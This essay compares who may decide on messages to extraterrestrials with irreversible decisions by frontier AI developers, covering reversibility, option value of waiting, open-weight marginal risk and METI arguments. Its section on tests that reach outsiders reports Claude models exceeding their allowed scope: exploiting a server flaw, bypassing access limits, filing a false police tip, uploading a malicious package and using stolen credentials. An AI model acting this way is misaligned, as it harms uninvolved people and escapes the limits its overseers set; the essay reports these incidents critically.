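# When a small group may take irreversible AI decisions on behalf of all humanity

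## The question, and why messages to other worlds bear on it

A few companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of the steps they could take would affect everyone alive and might be irreversible. Whether such a small group may take these steps, and on what conditions, is a question of both ethics and government. Astronomers have debated a similar question since the 1970s, when a broadcast to other worlds lasting less than three minutes started an argument over who may send such a message, or answer one, when everyone on Earth would have to live with the result.

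### The Arecibo message

On 16 November 1974 the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico held a ceremony to mark the upgrading of its radio telescope, a 1,000-foot dish with a powerful new transmitter. The American astronomer Frank Drake, who directed the centre that ran the observatory, ended the ceremony by sending a message to the stars. The message had 1,679 binary digits, a number that is the product of two primes, 23 and 73. A recipient who noticed this could arrange the digits in a rectangle and see a crude picture of the numbers one to ten, the chemistry of DNA, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope. Drake aimed the message at Messier 13, a dense cluster of stars some 25,000 light-years away. His daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake, explains in Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* that the cluster was chosen because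 it would be overhead during the ceremony and the dish, which sat in a sinkhole, could point at only part of the sky.

Very few people helped design Drake's message. He asked his colleagues for suggestions, but most of them declined. *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020) estimates that the team had about four people. Richard Isaacman, a graduate student at the time who proposed some changes to the design, told Rosa-Aquino (2024), in *We sent a message to aliens 50 years ago*, that about 90 percent of the message came from "a 44-year-old white guy working on his own". John Davis, a member of the US Congress from Georgia, gave the word to transmit, but this was a ceremonial gesture for the guests, and no vote had authorized it.

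Few people objected to the broadcast. The most prominent objector was Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a Nobel laureate. *What If We Succeed?* (Sullivan, 1979) reports that Ryle urged that nobody attempt direct contact without international agreement, possibly through the International Astronomical Union. He argued that nobody could be sure the recipients would be friendly, and that they might see the Earth as a place to colonise and exploit. *Opposition to CETI* (daviddarling.info) quotes him as saying they might be "malevolent or hungry". The American diplomat Michael Michaud argued more mildly, also after the broadcast, that it had political as well as scientific consequences and that the benefits and risks of contact deserved public discussion.

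Sullivan, then science editor of the *New York Times*, thought a somewhat distorted report had alarmed Ryle. The signal would take 24,000 years to reach its target, and by then it would be so faint that nobody was likely to detect it. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell dismissed as absurd the idea that such a distant civilisation would come to enslave or plunder us. These are good answers to the fear that this particular message would bring harm, but they don't address Ryle's request for a rule about who may send one. Such a rule would also bind the next astronomer with a transmitter and a nearer target. Others have sent at least two dozen messages since, some of them to the seven roughly Earth-sized planets of the star TRAPPIST-1. Even the Arecibo beam will pass closer stars on its way. The astrobiologist Abel Méndez and his colleagues estimate that the first is 395 light-years away,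 so the message will arrive there in about 2369, and a prompt answer could reach us by about 2764.

Isaacman remembers thinking the whole thing was "really cool" but not especially important. He now describes it as a technical demonstration that became something with profound philosophical implications. People may act on everyone's behalf without intending to, and realize it only afterwards.

### Listening, sending and replying

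Astronomers distinguish three activities, and the case for asking permission differs among them. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) involves only looking and listening. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals to other stars before receiving any. The third activity is replying to a detected signal.

*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) compares the first two to passive and active sonar. A submarine's crew can listen in silence, or they can send out a "ping" and wait for what comes back. Those who favour METI have a serious argument for transmitting, which the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev called the SETI paradox. A search for deliberate beacons can succeed only if some civilisation builds them. If every civilisation only listens because that seems safer, there will be no beacons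 to find.

Researchers disagree about whether replies count as METI, according to *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018), which defines METI by the transmission of beacons and other invitations to contact. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) separates replies from METI. It is the newest version of the astronomers' voluntary post-detection protocol, which dates from 1989 (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, 2025). Under it, astronomers who confirm a signal should not reply until international consultations have taken place. A footnote excludes METI from the declaration as a "separate and distinct subject".

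Under the document, an astronomer who has detected a signal should wait for international consultation before replying, but there is no instruction for one who has detected nothing and wants to transmit. Someone who replies knows that somebody is there and roughly how far away, and the sender of a first message knows neither, but that ignorance hardly seems a reason for less care. A reply also follows an event that astronomers in many countries may have witnessed, which provides an occasion for consulting them. METI has no such occasion, because it begins when people who could just as well refrain decide to start. In that respect it is the closer parallel to building a new kind of AI.

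### Frontier developers and the decisions they make

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters, called weights. The developer trains the model by running it on large amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights until the output improves. A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Many businesses called "AI companies" do not do this. *AI Companies Documentation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, sets apart firms that build applications on other people's models, cloud companies that rent out computers, and chipmakers.

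Regulators need something they can measure, and they often choose the amount of computation used to train a model. Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations for models that may pose "systemic risks". The drawback of a fixed threshold is that more developers can reach it as chips improve, while the frontier moves with the best models.

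In late 2026 there are five frontier AI developers on a strict count and perhaps a dozen on a generous one. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* says "a handful" of companies are building the most powerful systems, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the largest: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, the smallest of these could use computing power equal to about 615,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and the largest could use about 1.7 million. The generous count adds six leading Chinese firms, with about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The lag between the two groups may be short. On Epoch AI's measure of cyber skills, models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by six or seven months, and the highest-scoring of these downloadable models is GLM-5.3,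 from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

These organisations make five decisions, usually with little involvement from outsiders. The developer decides whether to train a more capable model, without being able to foresee everything the model will be able to do. It decides whether its own staff may use the model, and the public may not hear about that use for months. It may then offer a hosted release, in which customers send requests to a model on computers the developer controls, so the developer can still change it or switch it off. Or it may choose an open-weight release and publish the model's parameters, after which anyone can copy, run and alter the model and nobody can collect the copies. Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company or by releasing it to others.

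The remaining decision is how much of AI research to hand over to AI. It is easy to overlook because researchers make it a little at a time, whenever they give a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software with limited supervision) a job they would once have done themselves. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of such agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. This figure doesn't measure how much of the research the agents can do unaided. Still, if AI systems come to do most of the work of designing their successors, it may be hard to say when anyone decided that they should.

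### What the two cases share

People connected aliens with AI before today's AI companies existed. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, describes scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, spending an afternoon on whether AI would revolutionise the world or destroy it. In 1965, the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky had already listed the creation of artificial intelligent beings among the crises that might destroy a civilisation. More recently, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has likened building superhuman AI to meeting an advanced alien civilisation. These comparisons concern what we might encounter, but the similarity that bears on permission is between the people who try to contact aliens and the people who build AI. That similarity would hold even if AI turned out to be nothing like an alien.

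In both cases, a few people can act without a mandate from anyone, and everyone, including people not yet born, may bear the consequences. Drake had the use of a telescope. An AI company has much more, with investors, customers and, for the most part, legal permission to do business, but none of these amounts to authority from people outside those arrangements. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf observes in Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* (2022) that messages have gone out because a few people decided to send them and the rest of humanity did not care to notice. The decision may also be irreversible. A radio signal cannot be recalled, and published model weights are almost as hard to recover. Whether other AI decisions can be reversed is more open to argument.

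### Where they part

The plainest difference is money. Nobody expected the Arecibo message to earn anything, whereas Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and must hope to earn it back. A developer that holds off may also see a competitor go ahead. These pressures give AI companies a motive to judge their own plans leniently and a reason, sometimes a fair one, to say that their restraint would change nothing. Profit and rivalry also arise in contact with other worlds. One of the later transmissions to the stars was an advertisement for Doritos. States and corporations would presumably want to be the first to obtain a valuable alien message, and *Beyond The Beacon* (Cowing, 2026) deals with competition among them after astronomers detect a signal rich in information.

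The two cases also differ in timing. The consequences of most interstellar messages, if any, are centuries or more away, while those of an AI model may appear within months or years. The gap is smaller for nearby targets. Students in Puerto Rico have designed a message for Teegarden's Star, 12.5 light-years away, which could bring an answer in 25 years. Still, an astronomer would usually lose little by spending a decade consulting the world, while a decade's delay in AI would be a very large concession. But AI's speed is also a reason for delay, because a mistake that spreads in months leaves less time for anyone to notice and correct it.

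Developers can also gather evidence about an AI model by testing it before release and letting a few people use it first. Nobody can do this with a civilisation that hasn't been found, so the METI debate has relied on analogies with human history and guesses about alien psychology. The advantage is limited, because tests only show how a model behaved in those tests, and the behaviour people most want to know about may appear only at a scale or level of ability that nobody has tried.

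Finally, the benefits of AI are already visible, while those of contact remain as conjectural as its dangers. OpenAI serves about a billion people, by Epoch AI's figures, and anyone who proposes a halt must explain to them what they would be giving up. So a verdict on METI does not carry over to AI. Someone might reasonably oppose all METI because they think nothing is lost by waiting, and still want AI development to continue.

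Fewer people can act alone in AI than in messaging other worlds, a difference that is less often noted and that favours AI. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning points out in Scientific American that sending a message no longer takes a government facility, and that there are probably transmissions nobody has recorded. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and for now only a few people are in a position to act alone at the frontier. The number matters because the more people who can each act alone, the more likely it is that the most optimistic of them will, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

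### Three questions that people confuse

Much of the disagreement over METI, and over AI, comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether the act is wise, who is entitled to decide on it, and whether people will obey a rule if there is one.

Scharf treats the first two questions as separate, asking both whether METI is dangerous and whether any one group should speak for the species. If Bracewell was right and the Arecibo message was harmless, Drake did nothing reckless, but it is still fair to ask why the choice was his. Had every nation voted for the broadcast, he would have had the authority to send it without knowing any more about who was listening. Hatfield and Trueblood leave the merits of METI to others and ask only how the decision ought to be made. Michaud told Nautilus that the purpose of the sceptics "is not to prevent communication" but to have a rational decision.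 An AI company that responds to a demand for consultation with its safety results, however good they are, has not answered its critics' question.

Whether people will obey a rule is a separate question from whether the rule is wise or the body that adopted it is legitimate. Those with the transmitters or the chips may ignore a wise rule from a legitimate body, and people may obey a foolish one. Astronomers' protocols are voluntary, and so are many of AI developers' promises. Compliance matters when judging a single act as well as when setting policy, because the value of one group's restraint depends partly on what the others will do.

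Some of METI's critics have long thought the problem extends beyond astronomy. In Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), a group of them welcomed the suggestion that humankind needs some means of deciding long-term issues that could threaten its future. No such means exists yet, so anyone judging a proposed act must work through it one question at a time. The sections below take these questions in the order such a person would: whether the act can be undone, how dangerous it is, how many others could do it, whose consent it needs, how to ask for that consent, and how to assess a group's claim that it cannot wait. Later sections cover the record of voluntary rules and what the law requires.

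## Can the act be undone, and would it change anything?

An act is irreversible when people are unable or unwilling to do what it would take to undo its main effects. This is harder to judge than it sounds, because a company may be able to switch off a model but not undo what the model did while it was running. Switching it off may also involve losses that the company will refuse to accept when the time comes.

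### What a developer can take back

A hosted release is the easiest of a developer's decisions to reverse, because customers never hold a copy of the model. Anthropic had to reverse one within days. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June it received a 90-minute ultimatum from the White House before the Commerce Department forced both models offline. The government had barred foreign nationals from using them because of an alleged way to bypass their security features. According to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*, Anthropic cut off everyone and said this was the only way to comply. It also objected that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

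So withdrawal works, and quickly, but a government compelled it here, so we learn little about whether a company would do the same unprompted. Withdrawal also disrupts the work of people who use the model. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that any team relying on a single model now knew it could lose that model without warning. The disruption presumably grows as more people build their work around a model, so a developer can more easily withdraw it in the first week than in the third year.

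Anthropic kept the weights, so it could have restored the models the next day. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can always release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them after release. Three of the paper's contributors work for Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, so this admission goes against their employer's interest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the developer also loses the ability to cut off a user or watch for misuse.

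According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a developer whose weights leak is in effect as unable to shut down what others build with them as one that published the weights on purpose. A hosted model is therefore reversible only while its weights stay secure, and the developer takes on the risk of theft when it trains the model, before releasing it. Deleting the model would not erase what the developer's staff learned by training it, or what competitors learned from hearing that it worked.

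### Tests that reach outsiders

A developer that uses a model only inside the company poses little risk to anyone else if the model just produces text for an employee to read. Once the model can use the internet, it can act on the property of people who don't know that a test is under way.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers four kinds of case. Claude models ran commands on a server through a flaw in its software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

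Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) has the fullest account of the case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page had no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it in the second week of October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that by then the tip had long been marked as spam in the website's records, and no detective had seen it.

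Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair given what is known, but in this case a spam filter prevented the harm. For 72 days, nobody who could have withdrawn the tip knew it existed.

The company's earlier cases were more serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents found in a search of 141,006 test runs. In the tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further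 in. PyPI's defences removed the package, which stopped new downloads but did not help the 15 systems that had already run it. In another test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Outside testers have had the same trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

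Internal use reaches outsiders as soon as a model can change, break or take something the developer doesn't own. The public release date matters less here than when somebody connects the model to the internet. Anthropic has in effect accepted this by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### What waiting is worth

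In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. People who leave the land alone can still build on it later, but people who build now can't use what they later learn about its value. A planner who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will therefore build too often, even if the planner has no particular dislike of risk. Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The benefit of delaying an irreversible act until more is known is called the option value of waiting.

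Suppose an act gains 100 with probability 0.7 and loses 200 with probability 0.3, and that waiting a while would cut the gain to 90. There are three cases:

- Act now: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.
- Wait, learn the truth, and act only if the act is good: 0.7 × 90 = 63.
- Wait, learn nothing, and act anyway: 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 200 = 3.

Delay by itself lowers the expected value by 7, from 10 to 3. Knowing the truth adds 60, because it avoids a loss of 200 three times in ten. Delay is worthwhile only if it provides information, but in this example a little is enough. If waiting has a probability *q* of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing, its expected value is 3 + 60*q*, which is more than 10 once *q* is above about 12 percent. If waiting were certain to reveal the truth, it would be the better choice even if it cut the gain from 100 to 15.

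Acting now can be better than waiting if the act is reversible. Suppose a developer who finds the act harmful can stop at a loss of only 20. Acting now is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than waiting for perfect knowledge. This is a good argument for releasing AI models gradually and learning from their use, provided that someone really can limit the loss to 20. A developer who mistakenly believes the loss is 20 when it is 200 will act at once, expecting 64, but acting is then worth only 10, while waiting could have been worth 63.

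The arithmetic also gives a reason to ask anyone who proposes a delay what people will learn during it. A six-month halt could well be worthwhile if outside experts test a model in that time, but a halt with no tests planned is close to the third case. The answer is less clear for METI, since better telescopes may show whether a target planet has life, but it is doubtful that waiting could reveal anyone's intentions.

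### "They already know we are here"

None of this matters if the act changes nothing. METI's supporters often say that radar and broadcasts leaking into space revealed the Earth long ago. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, argues in *Instead of Waiting for E.T. to Phone, Let's Call E.T* (Drake, 2015) that any civilisation advanced enough to come here and destroy us is advanced enough to have picked up the leakage, so it is too late to hide.

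Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, put numbers to this. The greatest distance *r* at which a given receiver can detect a signal follows

*r* ∝ √(*PG* / *Bν*),

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* (the gain) is how tightly the antenna focuses it, *B* is the bandwidth, or the range of frequencies over which the signal is spread, and *ν* is its frequency. Bandwidth makes an enormous difference. A pure tone concentrates its energy at one point on the dial and is easy to pick out, but carries almost no information. For a listener with a square kilometre of antennas, Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate these limits:

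| Signal | Limit of detection (light-years) |
|---|---|
| Arecibo's planetary radar, pure tone | 200,000 |
| US PAVE PAWS missile-warning radar | 60,000 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 |
| Arecibo's radar, spread over a wide band | 4.5 |
| Lone Signal, a messaging project | 1.5 |
| Mobile phones and television, broadband | 0.03 |

They conclude that listeners are much more likely to have noticed the leakage than any message sent so far. The messages were very short and weaker than the signals from the big radars, while the leakage has continued for decades.

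The physicist James Benford agrees in *Whispering At The Stars* (2017) that the messages are weak. In 2017 the group METI International used an antenna in Norway to send prime numbers and music to Luyten's Star, 12.4 light-years away. Benford puts the signal's effective power at a hundredth of Arecibo's. He says telescopes like ours could not read it at that distance, and a larger one that added up the signal over time might detect the energy but would lose the content. But he also denies that the leakage has revealed us, because in his view television and radar signals are so broad and unfocused that they fade into the noise before they leave the Solar System.

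Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides consider different radars. Benford's example is the short-range radar at San Francisco airport, while Haqq-Misra and colleagues exclude civilian navigation radars from their analysis because those radars are so weak. Haqq-Misra and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about powerful military and astronomical radars. Even by an older and more modest estimate from the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan, which a reader quoted beneath Benford's article, a dish the size of Arecibo's could detect a missile-warning radar from 15 light-years away.

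Nearly all of the galaxy has yet to receive the radar signals that reveal our existence, although we can no longer stop them. Radar is less than a century old, so a beam that someone could detect at 60,000 light-years has travelled fewer than 100. The beams also leave Earth like pins from a pincushion, in Haqq-Misra and colleagues' comparison, so a great many stars have never been in one.

This argument is also an awkward defence of METI, because a message fainter than the leakage is harmless but seems pointless to send. Shostak has a possible answer, which is that a stronger message would make a difference only to listeners who couldn't hear the leakage, and they would be too backward to threaten us. This assumes that everyone who could detect the leakage has looked. Benford notes that a listener with a very sensitive telescope sees only a tiny patch of sky at a time, and a beacon is meant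 to attract someone who could have noticed us but hasn't. So the argument excuses the messages people have sent so far, but not the transmissions that might succeed, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues think would have to continue for hundreds or thousands of years.

### Marginal risk

Developers who publish weights similarly argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other models, books and search engines. If several equally capable models are already free to download, one more can add little danger.

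OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning in August 2025, when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers gave the added harm more weight than they had for earlier releases, because they would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. They trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and compared it with rivals such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which they tested without such training. If anything, this difference exaggerated the danger of gpt-oss relative to its rivals. According to Zhang's summary, the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge for biological work, and the leading open models scored about the same. The researchers still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

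Other evidence also supports the argument. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need so much computing power that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them, and they find no substantial evidence that open release makes a loss of control over AI more likely. Unlike a message to the stars, an open-weight model also has some benefits that don't depend on what makes it dangerous. A hospital can run one without sending patient records elsewhere, and researchers can study its inner workings. A model might add a good deal to these benefits and very little danger. But the benefits and dangers can't be fully separated, because skill in biology and programming is useful to almost everyone, including people who mean harm.

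The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with, and Zhang notes that the shared baseline such comparisons need is often hard to establish. A hosted model is a poor baseline because its developer can monitor and withdraw it, whereas an open model that merely equals it puts the same ability permanently beyond recall. Other open models are a fairer baseline, but each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases raises the number of people able to do some dangerous thing by 5 percent, the number rises by more than 60 percent in total, even though no single developer has done much.

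A release may also bring forward something that would have happened anyway. Open models trail the closed frontier by only months, so a developer that publishes a frontier model today might reasonably say that equivalent weights would be on the internet by next autumn regardless. But the effect of the release is marginal only if those months don't matter, and others would have had them to repair software and prepare defences. They don't get that time back.

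### What delay costs

Doing nothing can also be irreversible, which people who urge delay sometimes overlook. About 60 million people die every year. If a technology would prevent one death in a hundred, each year without it would mean about 600,000 more deaths, which nothing done later could reverse. The calculation should count these deaths as part of the difference between the gain of 100 and the gain of 90. If a delay would destroy nearly all the benefit, going ahead is better by the same arithmetic.

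How much weight this deserves depends on whether we count everyone who might ever live or only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included all possible future people. He estimated that delay would prevent an enormous number of future lives, but concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who counts only the living will accept far more risk to avoid a delay, because many people alive today would die during even a short one.

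The loss from a delay also depends on what is delayed. A halt in training more capable models need not stop doctors from using the present ones, so the loss is the extra good that the new models would have done. If a developer withholds a model's weights but offers it as a hosted service, people lose only what openness adds, such as private and offline use or adaptation to languages the developer has neglected. A forecast of lives saved deserves the same scrutiny as a forecast of disaster, especially when it comes from a company that would profit from both speed and optimism.

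### Signs of a wrong label

A claim that an act is reversible deserves suspicion when it describes only what will happen to the product. Switching off the model, for example, would not undo the effects on people who installed the package during the hour it was available.

Another bad sign is that harm would spread faster than anyone would notice it. Anthropic's first search for break-ins relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. The company found these only in August 2026, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). To its credit, it then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad, but it could not have undone the January incident during the seven months it didn't know about it.

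The developer of a hosted model can correct a fault for every user at once. With an open-weight model, as Tse and colleagues observe, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it, and a person who deliberately removed the safeguards is unlikely to do so.

No one should rely on a developer's power to withdraw a model if the developer has no plan for using it. If it can't say which finding would lead it to withdraw the model, who would give the order and what would happen to customers, it probably hasn't worked out whether it could afford to. Decisions made in small steps, such as handing research over to AI, may also be hard to reverse. A manager can take back any one task the next morning, but after two years of handing tasks over, the staff may no longer be able to do the work themselves or understand the code that the agents have written.

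## How to weigh a danger nobody can measure

To judge whether an irreversible act is worth delaying, people need some idea of how likely it is to do harm. Nobody has a figure for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), and the experts who offer one for AI disagree by a factor of a hundred or more, but people still have to decide. METI's supporters and critics have argued for decades with almost no data, so their debate is a good place to see which ways of reasoning from ignorance are sound.

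### Why sending might be dangerous

Critics of METI argue first from age. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, while the galaxy has had billions of years to produce other civilisations, so any that might answer is very unlikely to be as new to radio as we are. John Gertz (2016), in *Reviewing METI*, thinks this is close to a law. Gertz once chaired the board of the SETI Institute, which rejected a proposal to start transmitting.

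His inference holds even under quite cautious assumptions. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite an estimate by Frank Drake that civilisations last 10,000 years. If we met one at a random point in its life, the chance that it was in its first century would be 1 percent. But Gertz (2016), in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, also insists that aliens are millions or billions of years ahead of us, which doesn't follow, because no civilisation would be that old on Drake's estimate.

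Nobody knows what an alien civilisation would want. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, repeat Stephen Hawking's comparison between humans contacted by aliens and the peoples of the Caribbean after Columbus landed. Thomas Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, objects that human history is a sample of one. He is right, but this objection counts equally against the optimists. In Cato Unbound's *Should humanity shout to the galaxy "We are here!"?* (2014), the economist Robin Hanson is disturbed that so many people in the field think aliens must be overwhelmingly friendly.

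Carl Sagan thought so because he expected aggressive civilisations to destroy themselves early. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, answers that rabbits are unaggressive but very expansionist. Gertz adds that dolphins are sociable with one another but look like heartless killers to a squid.

Aliens would also need a motive to harm us and a way to do it. Gertz accepts that nobody would cross the galaxy for food or minerals they have at home. That leaves fear, because a civilisation that heard from us might decide to strike before we could. Known physics would allow such a strike. Brin describes a rocket that hits a planet at a tenth of the speed of light, and at that speed each kilogram carries the energy of about 100,000 tons of TNT. He offers this only to refute the claim that distance makes us safe, and doesn't call it likely.

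Cortellesi doubts that fear would lead to an attack, because the attacker would be acting on outdated information. Our signals would be 1,000 years old when they reached a civilisation 1,000 light-years away, and Brin's rocket would take another 10,000 years to arrive. By then we might have died out or become formidable. This is a good reason for a cautious civilisation to leave us alone, but a nervous one might see it as a reason to strike early.

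METI's critics have shown little more than that a catastrophe is possible. Brin concedes in a comment on Centauri Dreams (2013) that any one bad outcome may be improbable, but he complains that METI's supporters won't admit that nobody knows the odds, "not even within many orders of magnitude". He still thinks the critics' case is strong enough, because the risk falls on everyone's descendants and little would be lost by talking first.

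The critics also argue from the silence. In Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What's Out There!* (2014), Brin reasons that if powerful civilisations are silent, either they are absent or they know something we don't. Gertz also suspects that the silence may be a warning, but he tells impatient colleagues that the search has barely begun. He says the SETI Institute has examined fewer than one star in 50 million, for ten minutes each. If so, the silence is very weak evidence of anything, including danger.

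### Why silence might be dangerous

Douglas Vakoch, who founded METI International, argues in Cato Unbound's *The Importance of Active SETI* (2014) that contact may not happen unless we take the initiative. The zoo hypothesis, which Gertz calls perfectly plausible, is that aliens have noticed us and are waiting for a deliberate signal. In *This Is Why Sending Messages to Aliens Might Be a Good Idea*, Vakoch proposes sending messages to nearby stars to test one version of it.

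Treating a message as an experiment, however, means listening for a reply. Gertz points out that someone who signals a star 29 light-years away should be listening 58 years later, and for years after that, with telescopes around the globe so that one of them always has the star in view. He knows of no METI group that has arranged this. Anyone who sends without arranging to listen accepts all of the danger and may miss the benefit. Cortellesi replies that there are decades to build the receivers, and that ordinary SETI would do the listening. That deals with the equipment, but someone still has to make sure that telescopes are pointed at the star when a reply could arrive.

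Alexander Zaitsev (2011), in *Rationale for METI*, argues that silence could kill us. He says that a ban on powerful transmissions must also cover the radar that tracks dangerous asteroids, and that a civilisation that hides in fear will lose interest in everything and die out. The asteroid danger is real, but a ban on messages need not cover radar. Gertz suggests that operators mute the beam whenever an asteroid passes in front of a nearby star. Zaitsev gives no evidence that apathy has ever destroyed a civilisation, or that people who only listen are prone to it. He concedes in an earlier essay, *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, that nobody can strictly prove METI necessary.

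A better argument for METI's supporters is that the possible benefits of sending a signal are as unknown as the dangers. In the programme of a workshop by METI International (2017), the astronomer Alan Penny says a signal might bring someone who destroys us, but it might also bring someone who stops us from destroying ourselves, or persuade a hostile civilisation to spare us. He concludes that because we can't estimate the chance of harm or of benefit, we have no rational grounds for choosing between sending and not sending.

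Gertz compares people who reason like this to a walker who knows nothing about mushrooms and eats whichever looks delicious. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know that some mushrooms are poisonous but don't know whether any aliens are dangerous. Penny's conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose a signal is exactly as likely to bring a rescuer as a destroyer, and let *d* be the chance that we would otherwise destroy ourselves. On average, a rescuer adds *d* times the value of our future, because we would have lost that future only in that proportion of cases. A destroyer removes 1 − *d* times that value. The two balance only if *d* is one half. So even someone who accepts equal odds should keep quiet if they think humanity will probably survive unaided, unless contact has enough other benefits to outweigh the expected loss.

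Penny also asks why METI's critics don't want to ban SETI, since listening might be dangerous too. Their answer is that a listener reveals nothing and, as Billingham and Benford say, nobody is obliged to reply. Still, Gertz himself imagines a message containing the recipe for a self-replicating toxin, and wants officials to vet any message before the public sees it.

### Haqq-Misra's proof

Jacob Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, tries to prove that no amount of research could settle this debate. He writes the value of METI as

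*U* = *p*⟨*M*⟩ − *C*,

where *p* is the probability that aliens detect the signal, ⟨*M*⟩ is the average value to us of what they then do, and *C* is the cost of transmitting. The average combines good and bad responses, each weighted by its probability. What he calls the METI risk problem is whether ⟨*M*⟩ is positive or negative.

His proof uses the halting problem. Some computer programs eventually stop and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program and every input, which of these will happen. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. Haqq-Misra's argument has three steps:

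1. Suppose a machine can take in all our evidence and reach a verdict, "beneficial" or "harmful". If the evidence is insufficient, it stays in its starting state.
2. Build another machine that halts if, and only if, the original machine reaches a verdict.
3. Asking whether we can resolve the METI risk problem is now the same as asking whether the new machine halts. The halting problem is undecidable, so the METI risk problem is too.

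The proof runs in the wrong direction. A proof that a problem is undecidable must show that anyone who could solve it could also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra shows only that the METI question can be rephrased as a question about halting, which is also true of easy questions. For example, asking whether 91 has a factor other than 1 and itself can be rephrased as asking whether a program that looks for one ever halts. It does, because 91 is 7 times 13. His own machine has only three states and a fixed body of evidence to read, so we can find out whether it reaches a verdict by running it. Our trouble with aliens is that we have no observations of them, which is a different problem from the limit Turing found on what computers can work out.

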